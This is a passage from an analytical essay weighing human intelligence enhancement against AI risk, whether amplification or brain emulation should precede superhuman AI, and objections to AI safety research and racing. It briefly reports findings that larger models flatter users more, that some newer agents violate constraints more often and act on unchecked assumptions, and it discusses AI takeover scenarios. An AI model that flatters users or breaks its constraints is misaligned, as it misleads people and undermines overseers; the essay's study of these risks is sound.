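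Few people would use that order today. The scenario assumes emulation will arrive before human-level AI, and a wiring diagram of a fly's brain does not make this look likely. It also requires one person to get a long head start. If several people uploaded at about the same time, they could keep one another in check, and at first whoever owned the computers could switch any of them off. The upload would also need to know how to improve a human brain, which is a different skill from running one. Even so, an upload could be a tyrant even if it were a perfect copy of a human mind.

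### Races between parents and between states

A parent who dislikes enhancement may still buy it if other parents do. De Araujo expects some parents to feel financial and emotional pressure to enhance a child who would otherwise fall behind in competing for university places and jobs. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies are already creating this pressure. Much of the benefit would cancel out. If every applicant gained five IQ points, a university with 1,000 places would still reject the same number of people, though society might gain from better doctors and engineers.

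Many people seem willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits, including 61% of those in a study described by Dolan (2026) in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Older surveys found that only 13% to 28% approved of testing embryos for intelligence, but they asked different questions, so opinion may have changed less than it appears.

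Mistakes in such a race would harm children. *Questions and answers on our paper* warns that the genetic tendency towards higher IQ overlaps with risks for autism and anorexia, so parents who select for IQ may unknowingly select for those too. De Araujo compares two people with dyslexia. The first has it because a clinic edited her genes badly, and she can blame the clinic. The second came from an embryo that her parents chose over hundreds of others. She cannot say that a different choice would have been better for her, because she would then not exist. This makes it harder for victims of careless selection to hold anybody responsible.

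Governments could also race to enhance people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected countries that held back at first to follow once results began to show, for fear of losing out economically and militarily. This race is less urgent than the one over AI because a government that began a programme now would have to wait until the late 2040s for its first enhanced adults, and no official can be sure of staying in office that long.

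### Changed values

Enhancement could also change what people care about. Bostrom worried about this mainly for uploads, which could copy themselves easily. Suppose one kind of upload works all the time and doubles its numbers every month, while another spends half its time on music and friendship and doubles every two months. Starting from one of each, there would be about 17 million of the first kind after two years and 4,096 of the second. Hardly any uploads would then play music, even though no one had decided to abolish it. Bostrom thought such a process might be impossible to stop once it had started, so it would have to be prevented. Genetically selected or edited people would have children no faster than anyone else, so their societies would have many generations to notice a change.

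Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand when he wrote *Humanity's End* (2010), thinks that radical enhancement threatens human values even without evolution or tyranny. He accepts moderate enhancement but objects to raising important abilities far beyond anything possible for people today. He thinks we value many things because we are human, such as particular friendships, raising children and the satisfaction of mastering something difficult. A being a thousand times as intelligent might not share those interests, and might find its own family tedious. Its life could be excellent by its own standards without being one we have reason to want.

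One objection to Agar's argument is that children also lose interest in their toys as they grow up, and few adults regret it. The argument is strongest where the change is sudden and large enough to cut someone off from everyone they love. Even then, it is a reason for individuals to decline enhancement rather than for the state to forbid it.

Agar's separate argument about uploading is modelled on Pascal's wager. Nobody knows whether a computer copy of a brain would be conscious. If it would not be, a person who destroys their brain to upload has died. By the time uploading is possible, medicine will probably offer long and healthy lives to people who keep their bodies, so Agar thinks the possible gain does not justify the risk. The same uncertainty applies to whole societies, because a world consisting only of uploads might look busy but contain no conscious experience.

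### Would enhanced people count for more?

Most people think a human matters more than a mouse, and many say this is because humans have greater mental abilities. Enhanced people might use the same reasoning to claim they matter more than the rest of us.

Buchanan rejects the claim in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argues that a being has the full moral status of a person if it can understand moral reasons and answer to others for what it does. Someone who far exceeds this threshold is no more of a person than someone who barely meets it, just as an excellent driver has no more right to use the road than one who only just passed the test. The differences in ability among people today do not give anyone a higher status, and Buchanan sees no good reason to expect a second threshold above the first.

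Agar disagrees, reasoning in a 2013 paper from the levels of moral status we already recognise: stones have none, animals that can suffer have some, and persons have more. He thinks a level above persons is more likely than not, even if mere persons cannot understand it, as a mouse cannot understand morality. If so, beings at that level, or "post-persons", might be morally permitted to sacrifice ordinary people for their own great benefit, much as we use mice in medical research. Agar concludes that nobody should create post-persons, because ordinary people would have a serious complaint if post-persons existed, whereas beings who never exist cannot complain.

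Buchanan's argument is stronger, because three steps are weak evidence for a fourth that nobody can describe. But his theory would not protect anyone by itself. He recognises that enhanced people might treat others as inferiors whether or not they had good grounds, as powerful groups often have done. Equal moral status also doesn't guarantee equal rights. Adults stop children from voting or signing contracts because they think children lack the necessary judgement, and much cleverer people could say the same about us. Philosophers can show that such a claim is mistaken, but constitutions and courts would have to protect equal rights.

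### Compared with the risks of AI

The largest difference is speed. A child whose parents choose an embryo this month will turn 20 in 2047. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, when that child will be about eleven. Iterated selection could produce many generations in a few years of laboratory work, but the last generation would still have to grow up. Only implants and emulations could improve a mind in months.

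AI also spreads more widely and cheaply. Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies, while each enhanced child needs a pregnancy, a family and an education. An exceptionally able person can do a lot of harm, but still has to sleep and can be in only one place. Uploads would have the advantages of software, and their dangers would resemble those of AI in most respects. They might be less worrying in one way, because we know far more about what human beings want than about the goals of a trained model.

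It is harder to compare how easily people could undo a mistake. They can delete a dangerous model if they find every copy and the model cannot stop them. Enhanced people have a right to live and to have children, so they cannot be removed in the same way, and some of their children will inherit any edited genes. But a country can stop offering a treatment at any time. Those already treated will be few at first, will live among everybody else and will probably care about their unenhanced parents and friends.

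Human enhancement has much stricter oversight than AI in some respects. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. Brain implants must go through clinical trials. Embryo selection is less consistently restricted, since the United States allows clinics to choose embryos by polygenic score, although Britain does not license them to do so. These rules all protect patients and children from harm, but none covers the effects of a successful enhancement on everyone else. If a method proved safe for the child, many of the grounds for restricting it would disappear.

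### Who studies these risks?

Bioethicists and moral philosophers have done most of the work on what enhanced people might do to others. Savulescu led a centre for practical ethics at Oxford for two decades. Its members and critics wrote mostly about what is right and fair, and seldom tried to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Geneticists and statisticians measure what enhancement methods can achieve, and they have been the most useful check on both hopes and fears. Social scientists study demand for enhancement. The SIENNA Project, for instance, interviewed 1,000 people in each of 11 countries about genetics and human enhancement.

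International bodies mostly deal with one technology at a time. In 2021 the World Health Organization published recommendations on governing human genome editing, and in November 2025 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Professional societies concentrate on whether a treatment works. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated in December 2025 that the evidence did not support polygenic screening of embryos. It also considers selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine, so the doctors closest to the technology do not see studying its wider consequences as their job.

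Neither these bodies nor most people who rank global risks treat radically enhanced people as a leading research priority. Ord's table of existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020) has separate entries for AI, engineered pandemics and even supervolcanoes, but none for human enhancement. Bostrom's 2002 list gave the upload scenario a prominent place, and the Future of Humanity Institute published a technical roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, but the institute has since closed.

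This low ranking is reasonable for now for embryo selection, editing and implants, because they are weak or slow and regulators would have years to react. Iterated selection deserves more attention than it gets. The first healthy baby born from a laboratory-grown egg would show that its main technical obstacle had been overcome, and clinics could offer such eggs to infertile couples without mentioning intelligence. A few researchers could work out now which rules should be in place by then, at a small fraction of the cost of AI safety research.

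## Should making people smarter come before making AI safe?

Several of the writers most worried about AI want more research on making people smarter, despite the dangers of enhancement. They hope that much smarter people could solve AI safety problems that no one has yet solved. The plan depends heavily on whether those people could start work before superhuman AI arrives.

### Ranking technologies by their order of arrival

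Funders can use differential technological development to rank research when several powerful technologies are coming anyway, by asking how much safer each would make the ones that follow it. Bostrom used this test when he put superintelligence ahead of nanotechnology, which he thought would do little to make superintelligence safer.

The question of which should come first applies to brain emulations as well as to amplified humans and AI. A safe superhuman AI could probably help people enhance themselves or emulate brains without disaster, and amplified people or emulations might work out how to make AI safe. The main reason to leave AI until last is that it looks like the most dangerous of the three to attempt without help.

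While superintelligence is delayed, other dangers continue. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that a delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered diseases and all other non-AI dangers together carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and that a safe superintelligence would end those risks. A 40-year delay would then add about 4 percentage points of risk, so it would have to lower the risk from AI by more than that to reduce total risk. The paper lists cognitive enhancement among the things that could reduce AI risk during a delay. A war could increase it, and so could a stockpile of unused computing power that let AI advance abruptly afterwards.

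### The case for amplification first

In 2002 Bostrom listed intelligence amplification, information technology and surveillance among the technologies that could reduce many risks. These technologies could make people smarter, individually and collectively, and make regulations easier to enforce. He admitted in a note that enhancement would also help evil people achieve their aims, but thought it well worth promoting on balance. He also wanted superintelligence early, so he did not argue that enhancement should come before AI.

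Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares do want amplification first. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. They give their reasons for making people smarter in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website. They think people could in principle make a superintelligence safe, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists had the same trouble with recipes for gold, but a failure with superintelligence could kill everyone. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps beyond" him would notice their own biases and stop expecting bad ideas to work. But Einstein also spent his last three decades on a unified field theory that never succeeded,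 so even someone like him can misjudge an idea for a long time.

Enhanced people would also start with human emotions and motives. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" but still worry that an enhanced group might try to seize power. For that reason, the two would begin with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a carefully designed institution. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, adds that even if such people could not make AI safe, they might design better treaties or advance medicine so quickly that there was less reason to gamble on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not experts in the biology and are very uncertain whether the plan would work.

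Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification, makes a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He doubts that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and thinks it unlikely that today's level of intelligence is the safest. He concludes that raising it would probably help. The first claim is open to question, because if capability research depends on a small number of brilliant people, a world without them would get dangerous AI later, or never.

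His argument about trial and error is better. People may get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe, and careful thought matters most when experiments are impossible, so greater intelligence should help safety more than capabilities. The argument applies less to current AI systems, which safety researchers can test repeatedly.

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He is confident that genetic selection or editing before birth will work. He calculates that using existing genetic scores could add about 50 IQ points, once laboratories can put the chosen genes into a cell that develops normally. This is less than half of the target gain, but if these children varied as much as other people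 do, about one in 8,000 would reach the target.

Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects less of them. He thinks editing genes in an adult brain could add at most two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), partly because many of the relevant genes are no longer active. Brain implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major gain in problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

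### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Vinge could not show that amplification was safer than AI, and found some of his own proposals "a little scary". He feared that enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, he thought a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. His worry about people is as reasonable as it was in 1993, but a kinder machine is harder to count on now that developers train AI models instead of writing their goals by hand.

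Benson-Tilsen would offer enhancement to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be unethical and probably impossible. This would make an elite less likely, but nobody could ensure that the enhanced people worked on safety. Yudkowsky and Soares's carefully chosen team would be easier to keep working on safety, but more likely to become an elite.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen collects arguments that amplification could make things worse, though he does not believe all of them. Cleverer people would speed up whatever research depends most on difficult ideas. That includes speculative work on new kinds of AI, which is hard to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers. Capability research also divides easily into separate projects, so it can use thousands of fairly clever people, while safety research may need a few extraordinary ones. AI companies can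 also attract people with money and status. Laws against dangerous AI might not arrive much sooner, because persuading the public and negotiating rules take time however clever the negotiators are.

One commenter on the essay points out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks from AI, so intelligence alone evidently does not lead people to this work. Benson-Tilsen addresses the general worry in part 1, arguing that if society directs its cleverest people towards dangerous research, then society needs fixing, which will also take brainpower. But the enhanced people would choose careers before anyone had fixed it. He also suggests that smarter heads of AI laboratories would recognise the danger and stop. Legg's career is a reason to doubt this, since he recognised the danger in 2008 and went on to co-found DeepMind.

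The answer depends on how much amplification would speed up each kind of research. Suppose that, at today's pace, safety research would take 60 more years to make AI safe, and capability research would take 40 to produce a dangerous superintelligence. If amplified people doubled the speed of both, the times would fall to 30 and 20 years, and the superintelligence would still come first. Safety would come first only if they sped up safety research more than 1.5 times as much as capability research, and nobody knows whether they would.

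### How long amplification would take

Benson-Tilsen modelled the timing in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). In his example, amplified people have no chance of making AI safe for the first 20 years after somebody develops a method. They then work through ten stages of research in order, each taking two years on average, and finish about 40 years after the method appeared. Meanwhile there is a constant chance, h, that AI destroys humanity in any given year. If the method is s years away, the chance that they finish in time is

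(1 − h)^(s + 20) × [0.5 ÷ (0.5 + λ)]¹⁰, where λ = −ln(1 − h).

The first part is the chance that humanity survives until the research can begin, and the second is the chance that it survives all ten stages. The table gives the results for several values of h.

| Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | Method ready now | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 64% | 61% |
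| 3% | 30% | 26% | 22% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

In 2022, Benson-Tilsen described a 5% annual risk as "pretty aggressive". That rate puts the median date of a catastrophe 13 to 14 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 12 years away, but he also gives a 10% chance that it will take more than a century, so his forecast allows more time for amplification than the 5% row does. A smooth curve through his figures gives about a 37% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2047, when a child conceived this month would turn 20, and about a 23% chance that it is more than 40 years away. The plan's chances are much worse under Christiano's forecast. If his 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year applied to every later year too, the plan would have less than a 2% chance of success even with a method available today.

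No method of radically enhancing human intelligence exists. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one person thinks that spending $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong genetic method within five or ten years. Another guesses that it will take about 50 years before enhanced adults are 20 or 30 IQ points ahead, because a lightly modified generation would first have to grow up healthy.

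These figures allow a rough comparison with safety research. Suppose $1 billion would make a method available in five years instead of ten. At 5% a year, this would lower the risk by 2.4 percentage points, but only if superhuman AI is always fatal and amplified people always find the answer. If the AI has a 10% chance of being catastrophic and the plan has a 10% chance of working, the benefit is 0.024 points. In the invented comparison with pandemics, the benefit of $1 billion of AI safety work was 0.05 points. These benefits are close enough that a slightly different guess would reverse their order.

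### Should brain emulation come first?

Emulations would not need 20 years to grow up and could think much faster than people, although experiments in the outside world would still take as long as they do now. Researchers could also inspect every part of an emulation and test changes on copies of it. Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed in 2010 that researchers could emulate people whose motives they already knew.

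A faithful emulation of a person's brain would inherit that person's motives, but an imperfect one might not. According to Benson-Tilsen's overview, neuroscientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about the slower processes that thought also requires. Engineers might fill the gaps with whatever made the emulation perform well. The deeper brain regions, which strongly influence what people value, are also harder to model than the cortex because their cells are more varied. The emulation could therefore reason like the original person but want different things.

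Research on emulation could also produce dangerous AI by accident. Before anyone could copy a whole person, engineers might learn enough about the brain to build a machine that used some of its methods but lacked human motives. Such a machine would not be limited in size as a human brain is by the skull. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2026) in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, is sceptical of emulation mainly because of the danger, and would support a project only if he changed his mind about its safety.

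In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also pointed out that developing emulation first would mean two dangerous transitions, because people would probably still build superhuman AI afterwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and emulation carries a 10% risk. Emulation first is safer only if the emulations can lower the later risk from AI to about 11% or less, since 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8, the chance of avoiding catastrophe by going straight to AI. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the research produces brain-like AI first, and that such AI carries a 40% risk. The emulations would then have to lower the later risk to less than 2%. This is a strong reason not to speed up emulation unless somebody finds a way to keep the research from leading to brain-like AI.

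### Short timelines, long timelines and a halt

If superhuman AI arrives within about 20 years, enhanced children will be too young to help. Research on genetic amplification should then rank far below work on the AI systems companies are building now. Methods for adults could still matter, but none is close to making people as intelligent as Yudkowsky and Soares want. The exception is the amplification Vinge proposed, in which people work closely with computers. Safety and capability researchers both already use AI assistants.

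Amplification is more valuable if timelines are longer, but they have to be very long. In the "long timelines" scenario of Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, AI research is fully automated by the end of 2045, more than a year before a child conceived this month would turn 20. Forethought expects the safety community to have far more resources by then, and thinks it may lack good ways to spend them. An extra dollar for ordinary safety research would then achieve less, making a slow project such as amplification more attractive. Amplification would still have to help safety more than capabilities.

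An enforced halt would largely remove that last problem, because speeding up safety research even slightly helps if capability research has stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt come first. They write that amplification is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", and that the enhanced researchers would need years or decades. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the researchers' chance of finishing before a halt ended would depend on the halt's length as follows.

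| Length of halt | Method takes 10 more years | Method ready at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0% | 3% |
| 40 years | 3% | 54% |
| 50 years | 54% | 93% |
| 60 years | 93% | More than 99% |

A short pause would therefore achieve almost nothing through this route. If the pause lasted 40 or 50 years, having the method ready at the start would make a large difference, so there is reason to start some of the research beforehand. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* thinks people working on safety now are the most likely to solve the problem, but says it would be unfortunate to get a pause with no plan for using it.

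The table assumes that everyone obeys the halt. Inspectors can find large data centres, but would struggle to find a few people working on new ideas with ordinary computers. Enhanced people could be especially good at such work, so enforcing the halt would mean restraining people cleverer than those who designed it.

Large sums for amplification are hard to justify as a way of making AI safe until governments agree to a halt that could last for decades. A few million dollars could pay for the preparatory work, including research on whether amplification would do more for AI safety or for AI capabilities. TsviBT lists amplification's effect on existential risk from AI among the questions he would like applicants to study, and says his own essays leave much of the work undone.

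## Could the research distract, backfire or be the wrong priority?

Safety research could do harm as well as good. It might draw money and attention away from helping people whom AI is already hurting, or speed up the development of the technology it is meant to make safe. Some people who accept that the danger is real think technical research is the wrong way to reduce it.

### Present harms

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are among the best-known critics of the attention superintelligence gets. They would rather talk about the harm AI does now, such as reproducing racial bias or spreading false information. In 2023 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote a Scientific American essay titled "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Critics often add that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it distracts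 people from the faults of products already on sale.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what harm AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, or how much it would matter.

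The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after a correction for running many tests.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
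| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. People in Study 3 also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or misinformation.

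The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant could raise one rating without lowering another, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, raised this concern when she said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that the experiments leave open.

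*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, an essay from late 2023, covers evidence from policy and funding. Its author works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side. Interest in extinction surged that spring, yet President Biden's executive order on AI in October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The critics' organisations also kept receiving money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Gebru's institute also got a larger grant for a shorter period. The one sign of crowding out in the essay was at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

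The author also looked at Google searches for 14 critics, organisations and present harms. Interest in existential risk had no clear effect on searches for ten of them. It seemed to increase searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and to reduce searches for copyright and AI ethics. These estimates depend on a simple causal model that the author admits is inaccurate.

All this covers less than a year, and nobody knows how much the critics would have received if fewer people had been talking about extinction. Safety funding has grown greatly since then, but most of it comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also give heavily to causes such as global health and farm animals. If they hadn't funded AI safety, they would probably have given the money to those causes rather than to research on biased algorithms. The distraction objection is more plausible for legislators'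 time, because different AI problems compete for it directly.

The claim about companies is also open to question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction brings hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought both the investment and the talk. Concerns about present harms and existential risk also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk.

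### Safety research that advances capabilities

Training on human ratings is the best-known example of safety research that made AI more capable. Paul Christiano and others developed it partly as a step towards controlling advanced AI, and it helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Because the method was so useful commercially, other people might have found it soon anyway, and nobody can say how much time the safety researchers saved the industry.

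In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for the same overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 tests of general ability into a single capability score. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on tests of safety. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of their results, with every safety test scored so that higher means safer.

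| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally, for example over loans | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31% |
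| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

QuALITY is among the safety benchmarks because researchers used it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks were so closely tied to capability that a company could raise its "safety" scores just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. They thought it happened because people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants.

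These correlations show that more capable models score better on many safety tests, not that safety research speeds up capability research. A funder who pays for higher scores on such a test may unknowingly be paying for capability research, or for an improvement that would have come anyway. The negative correlations are more useful for choosing projects. Larger models flattered their users more and knew more about weapons, so researchers could not expect those problems to go away as AI improved.

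The strongest models in the study, such as Llama 3 70B, are now far behind the frontier, and the study mostly tested answers to questions. Later researchers have tested agents, which also take actions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, the model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was safe. Models' scores on the headline measure had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the correlation was 0.16 when the researchers counted only how often a model recognised safe behaviour as safe. The headline measure was also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results.

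Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, higher scores on this benchmark seemed to go with lower scores on another (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared when the sample was 18 models.

Greater capability does not reliably make agents safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents operating computers were generally safer on long tasks if they were better at following instructions, but even capable agents acted on assumptions they had not checked. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared new models with their predecessors in nine product families. The new model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in the other four, including Grok, where the rate rose by almost 23 percentage points. These results count against the argument that safety research is unnecessary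 because better models will behave better by themselves.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would use Ren and colleagues' measure to pay only for safety projects whose correlation with capabilities was below a set limit. This would screen out some mislabelled work, but the measure applies to tests rather than projects. Scores on sycophancy tests correlate negatively with capabilities, yet a team could reduce sycophancy with a training method that other people then use to make models better programmers.

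Safety research can also backfire when it succeeds, because a method that makes a model do exactly what its owner wants will also work for an owner with bad aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of whether malicious people could use its method. It also calls for research on ways to prevent an AI takeover that don't give anyone fine control over what models do. *Position* (2026) describes how alignment methods could help censors, but it opposes stopping alignment research because misaligned systems would do more damage as they became more autonomous.

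### Did the people who gave warnings help to start the race?

Several leading AI companies have founders or early backers who were worried about superintelligence. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind two years after his thesis called for preparation. Its first investors included Peter Thiel, whom the founders met through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first big funding round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been lead author of a well-known 2016 list of safety problems. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

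OpenAI's own people describe a similar history. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, recalls that the early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*). Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funding. The connections are real, though Altman may have been partly teasing a critic.

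It is much harder to tell whether dangerous AI will arrive sooner as a result. Google had a strong AI group before it bought DeepMind, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Somebody would very probably have built large language models without OpenAI, but it might have happened later and with less competition, and a few more years could matter a lot to safety researchers.

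Defenders of these companies argue that people worried about the risks will take more care in leading the field than whoever would otherwise lead it. McAleese estimates that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have more technical safety researchers than Meta. But OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for its safety team, and competing companies have to keep up with each other, whatever their founders believe.

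This history is a reason to distrust anyone who proposes to make AI safe by building it first. It is a weaker objection to research that does not involve building more capable models. More warnings also wouldn't attract many more builders now, because the industry's profits and prestige already draw people in.

### Harmful advice from a narrow field

Research could also backfire by giving governments bad advice. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, criticised their own field. They think that studying human extinction is vital, but argue that the most influential work on it relies on transhumanism and two other uncommon beliefs, that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live and that effects on the distant future matter most. The 2024 version cites a survey of philosophers in which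 fewer than a quarter accepted consequentialism, the much broader family of theories that includes maximising total well-being. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the members who replied were men.

Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on a few unusual beliefs, even though such beliefs can be true, creates "response risk", the risk that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do great harm. If nearly all value lies in the far future, almost any sacrifice today can look worthwhile. Their main example is an article in which Bostrom considers what to do if someone invents a technology that lets individuals destroy civilisation. He discusses making everybody wear a tag with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor with the help of AI.

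Some historical evidence supports them. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to keep far more military secrets. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and parts of it became the basis for lasting surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders had used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity.

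They would make four changes:

- Researchers would study what could cause extinction separately from the ethical question of how bad it would be.
- They would state their moral and factual assumptions openly.
- They would borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, where a risk depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond, as well as on the hazard.
- The field would recruit people with more varied values and backgrounds, and assemblies of ordinary citizens would examine its policy proposals before governments acted on them.

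The first three would require little and would probably improve the research. The case for assemblies is less certain. It relies partly on models in which a varied group solves problems better than a group of the best individuals, and on evidence that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars. Yet an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act by a huge majority. Cremer and Kemp could answer that citizens who have time to hear evidence decide better than frightened politicians, but the assemblies would then have to deliberate before the emergency.

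Cremer and Kemp also asked why scholars who blame new technology for most of the risk so rarely propose stopping it. They pointed to the 1976 treaty that bans changing the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on the subject. Some researchers in the field now support bans. But a ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with access to data centres, and perhaps restrictions on research. It would carry some of the response risk that Cremer and Kemp warn about, though inspecting a few hundred buildings is far less intrusive than watching everyone.

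### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI's staff accept nearly everything Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about the danger, but have mostly stopped trying to solve it through technical research. In January 2024, MIRI announced that this research was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) added a more hopeful reason for the change. The release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction, so an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time looked less impossible. By that December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-scale catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

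MIRI now aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a comment on a post by Roko, a member of its communications team said that MIRI also has a technical governance team and does some work in Washington, where its charitable status limits what it can do. It still does some alignment research, "though much less than before".

MIRI thinks the problem is as important as ever, but that technical research on it is no longer tractable in the time available. A halt would give researchers more time, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why that would help. In the model, AI stays safe only while people know how to handle systems more capable than any they have built. Suppose each generation of AI can help with safety research for a year before a better one replaces it. If competition doubles the pace, researchers get only six months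 with each generation, and companies will also want to spend more of that time on capabilities. Slowing down reverses both effects. A long enough halt would also leave time for the intelligence amplification that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

MIRI's research did not produce a way to make superintelligence safe, but that is weak evidence about whether the experimental methods most researchers now use will work. These methods have had successes since 2024, including Chen and colleagues' experiment. MIRI could reply that they fix faults people can already measure, whereas a superintelligence might have faults nobody can detect until it is too late.

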